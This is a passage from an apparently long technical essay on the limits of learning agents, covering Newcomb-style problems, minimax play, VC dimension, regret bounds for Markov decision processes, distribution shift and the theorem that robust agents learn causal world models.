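An opponent with a fixed way of responding and a limited memory eventually settles on one response to any policy the agent keeps using. The agent's rewards then depend in effect on its policy as well as its actions. Bell and colleagues study ordinary reinforcement learners in such environments, specifically *value-based* learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and come to favour the one with the highest estimate.

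One of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing 5 units of reward. A predictor that knows the agent's policy puts 10 units in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. If the agent does so with probability x, the predictor fills the box with probability x. Taking only the opaque box then earns an average of 10x, and taking both earns an average of 10x + 5.

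Whatever x is, taking both boxes earns 5 more, so a value-based learner shifts towards that action. But the average reward of the whole policy is

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. As the learner shifts towards taking both, its reward falls from as much as 10 per round to 5, and in the long run it loses 5 per round compared with the best policy.

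Bell and colleagues borrow a term from philosophy and call a policy *ratifiable* if, given that the agent follows it, no other action would do better than the actions it takes. If a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimates, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

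At least one ratifiable policy exists whenever small changes in policy have small effects on the environment, but a learner may never converge to one. In another example, Death predicts the probability that you will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and goes to each city with the probability it predicts for you. If avoiding Death is worth 10, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average. A learner that always takes the action it currently rates highest, apart from increasingly rare experiments, never gives the two cities equal probability and so never converges to any policy.

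Learners that vary their probabilities more smoothly did converge in experiments on a similar problem, if they became decisive slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions where even these learners almost surely fail to converge. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose all three actions equally often, and a learner that gets close to this policy tends to move away again.

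These results are about a method of learning, not about every possible agent. Suppose the predictor in a repeated Newcomb's problem bases its prediction on the agent's last m choices. Taking one box throughout a long batch of rounds would earn nearly 10 per round, and taking both would earn nearly 5. The batching method of Arora, Dekel and Tewari would discover that taking one box is better, because it tests what happens when the agent keeps making the same choice.

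Research on *performative* reinforcement learning, in which using a policy changes the environment, has met the same difficulty. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) shows that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions to a *stable* policy, one that is optimal in the environment it brings about. A different policy might bring about a better environment, and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for accepting stable but suboptimal policies.

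### Planning for the worst environment in a set

An agent could also plan for the worst response it considers possible. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of agents that represent part of their uncertainty as a set of environments to which they assign no probabilities. These agents apply Wald's rule to the set, like the pessimistic agents in the previous section. The set may depend on the agent's policy, so the theory can also describe predictors. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple agent of this kind for problems where the state never changes.

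In one test, two slot-machine arms had payout probabilities that could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. At worst, this earns 0.3 less per round than the first arm would, whereas always choosing the first arm can earn 0.5 less than the second.

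The comparison favoured the infra-Bayesian agent because the Bayesian agents were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't minimise worst-case regret, because it follows Wald's rule, which maximises the worst-case reward instead. An agent that chose the first arm at random in 37.5 per cent of rounds would have a regret of at most about 0.19 per round.

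In a second test, the agent faced Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. The transparent box was worth 1, and the opaque box was worth 10 or nothing. The agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor was right more than 55 per cent of the time, which is the best policy. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test used one arm that paid out with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had some chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world. These are the median regrets of that agent and of Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward:

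| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent against a badly mistaken prior, but in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times that of a well-informed Bayesian agent. The protection also depended on someone including the risky worlds in the agent's set. Aryal and colleagues note that the cautious agent's regret still grows linearly, so the impossibility results apply to it too.

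### A policy that no opponent can beat

In one important class of environments, an agent has nothing to fear from an opponent who knows its policy. Take a game with two players and finitely many moves, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Such a game is *zero-sum*. Let u(x, y) be the agent's expected score when the agent chooses its moves with probabilities x and the opponent with probabilities y. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* of 1928 states that

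max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

On the left-hand side, the agent chooses its probabilities first and the opponent responds to them; the right-hand side reverses the order. Both orders give the same number v, the *value* of the game, so a player who chooses well loses nothing by revealing their probabilities, as long as the action drawn from them stays secret. The agent therefore has a policy that earns at least v on average against every opponent.

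In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, v is 0. An agent that chooses each move with probability 1/3 is equally likely to win, draw or lose, whatever move its opponent makes. Its expected score is therefore 0 against every opponent, including one who has read its code.

The *exploitability* of a policy is how much the best possible opponent can gain against it beyond the value of the game:

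E(π) = v − (min over opponents of the expected score of π).

In rock-paper-scissors, uniform play has an exploitability of 0, and always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent can always play scissors. Bell and colleagues point out that against an opponent who sees the policy and plays the best response to it, only a policy with the highest guaranteed score can be ratifiable. Some value-based learners do learn uniform play against such an opponent.

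But uniform play has high regret against weak opponents. If the opponent always plays rock, an agent that always plays paper earns 1 per round and uniform play earns 0 on average, so its regret over T rounds is T. Uniform play therefore fails if failure means high regret, but not if it means being exploitable.

A learning agent can do well by both standards against simple opponents. Suppose it treats "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" as three experts and uses the weighting method described earlier. Scores here range from −1 to 1, which doubles the bound on its regret, so over 10,000 rounds it scores at most about 148 less than the best expert would have scored against the same moves. Against constant rock, it therefore scores at least 9,852. Against any opponent, it loses at most 148 in expectation, because the three experts' scores always add up to zero, so the best expert's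 score cannot be negative.

That bound concerns external regret, but an opponent with a long memory can still cause high regret in the wider sense. Suppose the opponent's first move is random. If the agent opens with a particular trigger move, the opponent plays rock in every later round, and otherwise it keeps playing at random. The best policy opens with the trigger move and then always plays paper, earning T − 1 on average. If the trigger is the move the agent is least likely to open with, the agent opens with it at most 1/3 of the time, so its regret is at least 2(T − 1)/3. Every agent therefore has high regret against some opponent in rock-paper-scissors, even though uniform play never has a negative expected score.

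The minimax guarantee covers only zero-sum games between two players, so it doesn't apply to traffic, where both drivers lose in a crash. It can also be of little use, since every policy has an exploitability of 0 in a game the agent is bound to lose. The theorem covers games with many moves, such as Go, if x assigns probabilities to complete plans for the whole game. However, Go has far too many plans to compute the best policy directly, so a program that plays it well may still be exploitable.

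## Classes of environments on which one agent can succeed everywhere

In a two-player zero-sum game, a single policy can guarantee at least the game's value on average against every opponent. One agent can also succeed everywhere in some other classes of environments. Finding where this stops being possible defines "large enough" in the claim that every agent fails somewhere in a large enough class. Learning theorists have found this boundary exactly for classification.

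### Counting the labellings that a class allows

Suppose the inputs are temperatures and the class consists of all *threshold rules*, each of which labels temperatures at or above some cut-off 1 and lower ones 0. Threshold rules can give a single input, such as 20 degrees, either label, but they can't give two inputs every combination of labels. For example, no threshold rule labels 20 degrees 1 and 30 degrees 0.

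A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules can label that set in every possible way. The *VC dimension* of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1. Rules that give the label 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it have a VC dimension of 2, because they shatter any two inputs but cannot label three inputs 1, 0, 1 in order. If a class shatters arbitrarily large sets, as the class of all labellings of the whole numbers does, its VC dimension is infinite. Even a class defined by a short formula can have an infinite VC dimension. One example has a single adjustable number w, and its rules label x according to whether sin(wx) is positive.

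Apart from some technical exceptions, a class of rules is learnable under every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that, for any margin ε and any probability δ, there is a number of examples with which one learner comes within ε of the error of the best rule in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. That number must be enough for every distribution of inputs, provided the test inputs follow the same distribution as the examples.

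For threshold rules, a learner can set its cut-off at the lowest temperature it has seen labelled 1. It then errs only on temperatures between the true cut-off and its own. Its error exceeds 5 per cent only if no example fell among the 5 per cent of inputs just above the true cut-off. The probability that 100 examples all miss this region is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. The calculation is the same for every distribution of temperatures and every true cut-off, so this learner succeeds on the whole class even though the class is infinite.

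If a class shatters 2m inputs, it contains every labelling of those inputs, so by the finite-sample theorem every learner with only m examples does badly on some rule in the class. For example, if a class has a VC dimension of 2,000, every learner that sees only 1,000 examples does badly on some rule in it. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough.

### Worlds in which every state stays within reach

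The usual model for agents is a *Markov decision process*. It has S states, and at each step the agent sees the current state and chooses one of A actions. The current state and action alone determine the expected reward, which is between 0 and 1, and the probability of each next state.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how easily an agent can get around such a process by its *diameter*,

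D = max over pairs of states s, s′ of (min over policies of the expected number of steps from s to s′).

If the diameter D is 20, an agent that knew the process could get from any state to any other in at most 20 steps on average. A process is *communicating* if its diameter is finite. The final doors have an infinite diameter, because no policy leads from behind one door to behind the other.

The UCRL2 algorithm is optimistic. Of the processes that are still statistically plausible, it picks the one that would allow the highest average reward and follows the best policy for that process. It recalculates whenever it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. If the optimistic guess is right, the agent does well, and if it is wrong, the agent gets lower rewards than expected and corrects the guess. A wrong guess may take the agent to a bad part of the process,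 but it can return in about D steps.

Jaksch and colleagues measure regret against T times the best long-run average reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that in every process with S states, A actions and diameter D, the regret of UCRL2 is with high probability at most

D × S × √(A × T).

They also prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least the order of

√(D × S × A × T)

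in some such process. Both expressions grow with the square root of T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

For a process with 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 20, the upper bound over ten million rounds is 2 million, or 0.2 per round, and the lower bound is about 141,000, or 0.014 per round. Both per-round figures fall by a factor of ten if the run is a hundred times longer. These figures omit constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal in practice. When they are included, and the allowed chance of failure is 1 per cent, the guarantee for UCRL2 is empty in this small example until about 13 billion rounds have passed.

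The process behind the lower bound consists of pairs of states, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. In the unrewarded state, each ordinary action leads to the rewarded state with probability 4/D. A single action in one of the pairs has a slightly higher probability of leading there. The agent has to find this action by trying many actions many times. When D is large, attempts rarely succeed, so a small difference takes longer to detect.

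With S, A and T as before, the two bounds per round grow with the diameter as follows:

| Diameter | Lower bound for every algorithm | Upper bound for UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Rewards never exceed 1 per round, so an upper bound above 1 per round guarantees nothing. In the last row, D equals T/(SA), the largest diameter the lower-bound theorem covers for this T. The lower bound there is proportional to T, but the omitted constant makes it only a small fraction of T.

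Suppose a class contains communicating processes of every finite diameter. UCRL2 eventually learns each of them, but no single number of rounds is enough for all of them. For every agent and every large T, the class contains a process on which the agent's regret after T rounds is at least a fixed fraction of T.

If the diameter is infinite, the bounds become vacuous, as Jaksch and colleagues point out. But an infinite or very large diameter can be harmless. Suppose an agent needs a million steps on average to enter a room that contains nothing of value, and one step to leave. The diameter is at least a million, but an agent that starts in the room loses only about one round's reward. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) therefore replaces D with the *bias span*, which is roughly how much total reward an agent with the best policy loses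 in the long run by starting in the worst state instead of the best. Up to logarithmic factors, the paper's algorithm achieves the lowest possible order of regret, √(span × S × A × T), without being given the span in advance. It still can't handle the final doors, because an agent that starts behind the wrong one loses an unlimited amount of reward.

A class can also be impractical to learn because its environments have too many states. A world with 100 on-off switches has 2^100 states, or about 10^30. By the lower bound, an agent that knows nothing about how the switches' effects are related may need far more than 10^30 rounds to learn such a world, even if it can always undo its mistakes.

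The class can include some processes that change. Jaksch and colleagues show that restarting UCRL2 at suitable intervals keeps its regret over T steps on the order of T^(2/3) if the transition probabilities and rewards change a fixed number of times and the diameter stays bounded.

### An optimistic agent for any finite list

Optimism can also work in environments where no state ever recurs. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, consider an agent that discounts future rewards geometrically and has a finite list of deterministic environments, one of which is the true one. The agent proceeds as follows:

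1. Among the environments that fit its history, it picks the one that offers the highest attainable value.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment.
3. If an observation or reward contradicts the environment, it deletes that environment from the list and picks again.

After some finite time, this agent always acts optimally. Each contradiction removes at least one environment and the true one always remains, so the contradictions must stop. From then on, the agent receives exactly the rewards that its chosen environment predicts. These are worth at least as much as the best rewards achievable in the true environment, because the agent chose the most promising environment from a list that included the true one. The agent may still be wrong about what its other actions would do, but trying them could not earn it more.

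Sunehag and Hutter also limit the number of mistakes. Let N be the number of environments on the list, and let each round's reward count γ times as much as the previous round's. The agent's value is more than ε below the best possible in at most

N × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ)

rounds. With ten environments and γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10, and the agent falls short by more than 1 in at most 230 rounds.

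When the environments involve chance, a history may never strictly contradict any of them. The agent then deletes an environment if the history's probability under that environment falls below z times its highest probability under any environment on the original list. With ten environments and z = 0.001, there is at least a 99.1 per cent probability that the agent's value eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value and stays there.

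The argument requires a finite list, because with an infinite list, contradictions could continue forever. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy has the same property for all deterministic computable environments.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, ignores losses that the agent can no longer recover. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 0.99 per round. Pressing a button permanently disables the lever, and the button then gives 1 per round in one environment and nothing in the other. The optimistic agent presses the button at once because it would get slightly more in the better environment. In the worse environment, it loses 0.99 in every later round but still counts as optimal. An agent that never pressed the button would lose at most 0.01 per round. Optimism thus leads an agent into irreversible traps, though it makes exploration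 efficient where mistakes can be undone.

### Similar environments that are hard to learn together

*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) tests whether a class is manageable if all its environments closely resemble one another. The environments share the same states and actions, and each run lasts H steps and earns a total reward between 0 and 1. A learner can experiment in environments drawn from some distribution and has to find a single policy that does well on average across them.

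Suppose that, for every state and action, the rewards in any two environments differ by at most x and the transition probabilities by at most y. Then the total reward of any fixed policy differs between the two by at most H(x + y), where H is the number of steps in a run. This classical result is called the *simulation lemma*. For example, if runs last 100 steps, the transitions are identical and the rewards differ by 0.0001, the totals differ by at most 0.01, so a policy that is good in one environment is good in all of them. If the rewards differ by 0.01, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of possible totals, so the lemma guarantees nothing.

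Malik and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, in a weaker and a stronger form:

- Under *weak proximity*, the environments have similar rewards and transitions, and a single policy is close to optimal in all of them *from the starting state*.
- Under *strong proximity*, a single policy is close to optimal in all of them *from every state*.

Weak proximity is not enough for one agent to succeed in every environment in a class. Suppose a building has a huge number of wings, each containing one prize every day, and each day stands for one environment. On any given day, the prize is in the same room number in every ordinary wing, but that number changes from day to day. In one special wing, the prize never moves. Somebody who wants a prize today can search any one wing. To find a prize every day by a fixed route, they need to know which wing is special, but searching that wing on any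 single day turns up one prize, just as searching any other wing would.

In the actual construction, the building is a binary tree with H levels of branching. The wings are the subtrees that begin halfway down, and the rooms are the final positions. The reward for reaching a prize is split into small rewards of order 1/H along the last part of the path, so the rewards in different environments never differ by much. The small rewards also make a prize easy to find in any one environment, because a learner only has to find the first one and follow the rest.

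The path to the fixed prize earns the full reward of 1 in every environment, so the environments satisfy weak proximity. A path into any other subtree earns almost nothing on average. A learner has to look inside the special subtree to recognise it, and the number of subtrees grows exponentially with H. With 100 levels there are about 560 trillion, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 18 years. Malik and colleagues prove that a learner needs exponentially many queries even if it can inspect any state without walking there.

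The example violates strong proximity, because someone in an ordinary wing needs a different route each day. When strong proximity holds, a simple method works. At each step, the learner samples many environments, tries each action in them, estimates how much reward is still attainable afterwards, and takes the action with the highest average. It works because, wherever the learner has ended up, a single continuation is close to optimal in every environment. In the building, this method could easily choose an ordinary wing, since every wing offers a prize every day, but no single route from there works on all days.

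With 100 steps, two actions, a margin of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 1.8 billion trial runs. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of runs by less than nine, but the number of subtrees in the hard example by about a quadrillion. The theorem assumes that all the environments share the same deterministic transitions and that the learner can estimate the attainable reward in any single environment. Malik and colleagues describe this setup as a toy setting, and suggest that the exact condition for efficient learning lies between weak and strong proximity.

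An agent that keeps learning while in use doesn't need to find the special wing, because it can search one wing each day. But training would hardly help it, since Malik and colleagues show that an agent needs exponentially many training queries to make this daily search substantially quicker.

### Learners that exist but take too long to run

A learner may also have enough data but need too much computation to use it. For communicating processes, a 2019 algorithm by Zhang and Ji achieved the lowest possible order of regret, but it required solving optimisation problems for which they had no efficient method. Boone and Zhang's algorithm was the first to achieve this order in polynomial time. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that even calculating how much regret is unavoidable in a particular process is computationally hard in general.

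Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study when learning is feasible in an environment containing things the agent cannot fully model, such as other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against every strategy in the class may lie outside it, so if both players use such strategies, both assumptions may be false.

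In a *robust bandit* problem, each hypothesis therefore describes the environment only in part. Each round, the agent chooses an option, called an arm, and an opponent chooses any outcome distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. The agent sees the outcome and has to learn which hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak compare its reward with the most that someone who knew the true hypothesis could *guarantee*. This guaranteed reward is 0.4 per round in the earlier test with two slot-machine arms whose payout probabilities could change every round. The standard is lower than that of ordinary regret because it ignores what the other arm would have earned against the opponent's actual choices.

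Sublinear regret and polynomial running time are not enough to define an efficient learner. A learner that takes exponential time can put off its calculation until so many rounds have passed that the calculation is short by comparison. It then meets both requirements, but only after a very long wait. Kosoy and Pathak exclude this trick by requiring regret of at most T^(1 − α) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α > 0.

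One such class has an efficient learner. Its arms are points in one ball and its outcomes are points in another, and both balls may have many dimensions. The reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome, with a further condition on how these equations meet the ball of outcomes. The learner starts by assuming that the opponent can do very little, and chooses the arm with the highest reward guaranteed under this assumption. It plays that arm until the average outcome strays too far from what the assumption allows, then widens the assumption and chooses again. The number of these revisions grows only logarithmically with T. The regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can achieve a lower order.

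Small changes to this class make learning *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient learner could also be used to efficiently solve a large family of problems, including the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody has found an efficient method. One such change is to let the outcomes form a triangle, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, instead of a ball. Another is to let the arms form an arbitrary shape with flat faces. In both cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis could not efficiently find the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which learning is hard even though finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known.

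NP-hardness is a claim about the worst case. Unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently, every efficient learner fails on some problems in an NP-hard class, but a learner could still do well on most of the problems it meets in practice.

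## What a guarantee is worth when the distribution shifts

The guarantee for threshold rules held for every distribution of temperatures, but only if the test temperatures came from the same distribution as the examples. The general guarantee for finite models has the same condition. With 1,000 candidate rules and 10,000 training examples, for instance, the probability is at least 99 per cent that every rule's error rate on new data is within 2.5 percentage points of its error rate in training. This calculation no longer applies if the new data come from a different distribution than the training examples, which researchers call a *distribution shift*.

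### How much a shift can cost

Let P be the distribution in training and Q the distribution in use. Suppose that every decision has a loss between 0 and 1, and call the expected loss the *risk*. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

This is also the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. At worst, all of it moves from inputs with a loss of 0 to inputs with a loss of 1, so

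risk in use ≤ training risk + TV(P, Q).

A classifier with a training risk of 0.02 therefore has a risk of at most 0.12 if the distance is 0.1. If the distance is 1, the bound is 1.02, which is no help because no risk can exceed 1.

These two numbers alone can't give a better bound. If the classifier always errs on some input, moving a tenth of the probability to that input from inputs it gets right raises the risk to exactly 0.12. But a large distance need not do much harm. Suppose one thermometer rounds to odd tenths of a degree and another to even tenths. They never show the same reading, so the distance between the distributions of their readings is 1, yet a threshold rule learned with one will usually work almost as well with the other.

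The bound depends on what we know about the shift. If no input is more than three times as likely in use as in training, the risk in use is at most 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. This bound doesn't apply if some inputs in use never occur in training.

When an agent acts over many steps, the effects of small shifts can add up, and the simulation lemma bounds the total. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for goals that a fixed policy either achieves or misses within n steps. If the distribution over next states moves by at most Δ for every state and action, the policy's probability of success changes by at most nΔ.

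### Choosing a set of distributions in advance

A designer who expects a shift can plan for it. *Distributionally robust optimisation* starts with an *uncertainty set* U, which contains every distribution that the guarantee is supposed to cover, and looks for the policy that minimises

max over Q in U of the risk under Q.

Suppose that a hospital takes 95 per cent of its scans with an old scanner and 5 per cent with a new one, and has to choose between two classifiers:

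| Classifier | Errors, old scanner | Errors, new scanner | Errors, current mix | Errors, worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 21% | 2% | 21% |
| B | 4% | 6% | 4.1% | 6% |

Ordinary training favours A. If U contains every mix of scans from the two scanners, the robust method chooses B, and the hospital can replace the old scanner without the error rate exceeding 6 per cent. The guarantee doesn't cover scans from a third scanner.

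The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Suppose U instead contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the training distribution. The worst-case risk of any classifier that always errs on some possible input is then its training risk plus 0.1 (up to a maximum of 1). Adding the same amount to every classifier's risk doesn't change which one has the lowest, so the robust method chooses the same classifier as ordinary training. Guarantees against small changes to an image use another kind of set, which limits how far each input can move.

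A *robust Markov decision process* applies the idea to agents. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set U(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. In 2005 Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed how to find the policy with the best worst case, provided that nature may choose from each set independently. The agent can then plan backwards one step at a time, almost as it would in an ordinary process:

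V(s) = max over a of (min over p in U(s, a) of (r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) under p)),

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state.

Planning is easier when the worst case is worked out separately for each part of the environment, but the resulting guarantee can be too pessimistic. Suppose a robot has to cross ten bridges. A sound bridge holds with probability 0.99 and a weak one with probability 0.95, and engineers know that at most one is weak. The robot's chance of crossing them all is then at least 0.99⁹ × 0.95, or about 87 per cent. If the worst case is worked out separately for each bridge, it allows all ten to be weak at once, and the guarantee falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Lu and colleagues say it is well known that such worst-case guarantees are conservative.

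### Adapting with unlabelled data

A learner may also be able to look at the new situation before it has to act. In *domain adaptation*, the learner has labelled examples from training and unlabelled inputs from the distribution in use. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, examines three assumptions that might make this work:

- The two distributions of inputs are similar, as far as the rules in the model can distinguish them.
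- At least one rule in the model has a low error on both distributions.
- Any given input has the same label, or the same probabilities of labels, in both.

Many methods rely on the third assumption, known as *covariate shift*. Ben-David and colleagues proved that this assumption is not enough, even when combined with either of the other two.

Threshold rules, which label a temperature 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it, show why. Suppose first that the distributions are not similar. All the training temperatures are below 10 degrees and labelled 0, while all the temperatures in use are between 20 and 50 degrees. If the cut-off is 15 degrees, every new label is 1, and if it is 50 degrees, every new label is 0. In both cases a single threshold rule labels all the data correctly. The learner sees the same data in both cases, and any prediction that is right in one is wrong in the other, so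 its expected error is at least 1/2 in one of them.

Now suppose that the distributions are similar but there may be no good shared rule. The training thermometer shows only odd tenths of a degree, all labelled 0, and the new one shows only even tenths. Two threshold rules disagree only on some range of temperatures, and every range has nearly the same probability under both thermometers, so the distributions are similar when compared on the sets where these rules disagree. But the even tenths might all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. The training data is the same either way, so the learner again can't tell which is true.

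With all the relevant assumptions in place, there is a useful guarantee. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), which Ben-David wrote with a different group of colleagues, shows that for every rule in the model,

error in use ≤ training error + d + λ.

Here d is the largest difference between the two distributions in the rate at which any two rules disagree, and λ is the smallest value that any single rule can achieve for the sum of its errors on the two distributions. If the training error is 0.02, d is 0.03 and λ is 0.05, the error in use is at most 0.10. The learner can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but λ depends on the labels in use, which the learner doesn't have. In the thermometer example, d is close to 0 and λ may be close to 1.

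### One set of data, two causal explanations

Even complete knowledge of the training distribution may not be enough to predict the effects of a shift. Suppose that a survey of 100 homes finds:

| | Someone coughs | Nobody coughs |
|---|---|---|
| Humidifier | 20 | 5 |
| No humidifier | 10 | 65 |

Coughs may lead people to buy humidifiers, or mouldy humidifiers may cause coughs. Either can produce the same survey figures, so surveying a million more homes would not help to choose between them.

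Now a landlord installs a humidifier in every home, and an agent has to predict whether somebody in a given home coughs. If coughs lead people to buy humidifiers, installing them has no effect on coughs, so people still cough in 30 of the 100 homes and the better prediction is "no cough". If humidifiers cause coughs, the rate of 20 in 25 applies to every home, so people cough in 80 of them and the better prediction is "cough".

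If each wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1, an agent that predicts "cough" with probability p has a regret of 0.4p under the first explanation and 0.6(1 − p) under the second. The larger of these is smallest at p = 0.6, where both are 0.24. So every agent that learns only from the survey has a regret of at least 0.24 under one of the explanations, even if someone tells it exactly what the landlord has done.

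### What a robust agent must have learned

The humidifier problem is an instance of a general theorem. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A *causal model* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. Someone with the model can calculate what will happen if an outside event changes some of the variables.

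The uncertainty set in the theorem contains all mixtures of *local interventions*. A local intervention changes a variable according to a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. It may set the variable to a particular value, as the landlord did, add a constant to it, or turn every yes into a no. A mixture applies one of several interventions, selected at random. The set includes interventions on variables that the agent can't observe.

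If an agent knows which shift has happened and has a regret of at most δ under every shift in this set, then someone who knows its policy for each shift can reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences its reward. Each probability in the reconstruction is within γ(δ) of the true value, where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The reconstructed diagram contains no false arrows, but it may lack arrows for weak effects. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under all these shifts. The regret is proportional to the model's error when that error is small.

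The reconstruction works by asking the agent what it would do after different shifts. In the humidifier example, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Tell the agent that every home now has a humidifier, and ask for a prediction about a home without giving any other information. Suppose the agent predicts "no cough".
2. Choose a second shift for which the opposite prediction is certainly right, such as one that gives every home both a humidifier and a cough.
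3. Tell the agent that the first shift happens with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Vary q to find the point where the agent changes its prediction.

If the agent is optimal, both predictions are equally good at the switching point, so the overall probability of a cough there is 1/2. Let p be the probability of a cough after the first shift. Then

qp + (1 − q) = 1/2, and therefore p = 1 − 1/(2q).

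A switch at q = 0.714 gives p = 0.3. The investigator then repeats the procedure for a shift that removes every humidifier. If p is again 0.3, humidifiers do not cause coughs. Assuming that nothing else causes both, coughs must then lead people to buy humidifiers. For larger diagrams, the method starts with the variables that affect the reward directly and works backwards along the arrows.

An agent whose regret can be as high as 0.01 may switch anywhere between about 0.707 and 0.721. The investigator's value for p then lies between 0.293 and 0.307. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles this error, in line with the theorem.

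Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two binary hidden variables. It recovered the causal structure much more accurately than random guessing, even from agents with relatively high regret.

The theorem also implies that an agent must fail under some shift in the set, with regret above δ, if its policies do not determine a causal model accurate to within γ(δ). At least one such shift must be among those the investigator asks about, since the reconstruction uses no others. But the theorem gives no probability that the agent will ever encounter it.

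The theorem rests on several assumptions, which are not equally restrictive:

- *The agent's decision must not affect the environment.* This is usually true of classification and prediction, but not of a robot that moves things around. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.
- *The agent knows the shift.* This makes the result stronger. An agent that has to work out for itself what has changed faces a harder task, so it needs at least as much knowledge.
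- *The best policy depends on the distribution.* If one decision were best whatever happened, the agent would not need to know anything.
- *The result holds for almost all parameter values.* An exception is a variable that changes how widely another one varies but not its average, when only the average matters for the reward. Such exceptions have probability zero if the parameters come from any smooth distribution.

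The most demanding condition is the size of the uncertainty set. Mixtures of local interventions can produce every possible distribution over the variables, far more than most agents will face. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent with low regret over a smaller set would reveal some causal knowledge, but not a complete model. Even the full set leaves out some real shifts, such as new variables or a change in which cases reach the agent.

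The theorem also helps explain when unlabelled data are useful for adaptation. If a vaccination campaign makes coughs rarer and fewer homes then have humidifiers, coughs probably lead people to buy them. A learner told about the campaign could infer this from the number of humidifiers alone.

### Agents that can achieve many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a similar theorem in which the agent's task changes instead of its environment. The agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in a fixed order, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals. A goal may also include a choice between alternatives.

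Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with an unknown probability p. An investigator can ask the agent to return to s and take action a 100 times, and let it choose between two goals with its first action in the task. If it starts with a, it succeeds when at most k of the 100 attempts lead to s′, and if it starts with b, it succeeds when more than k do. When p is 0.3, a competent agent starts with a if k is well above 30 and with b if k is well below 30. The value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of p.

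If the agent achieves every goal of depth up to n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, the error of this estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

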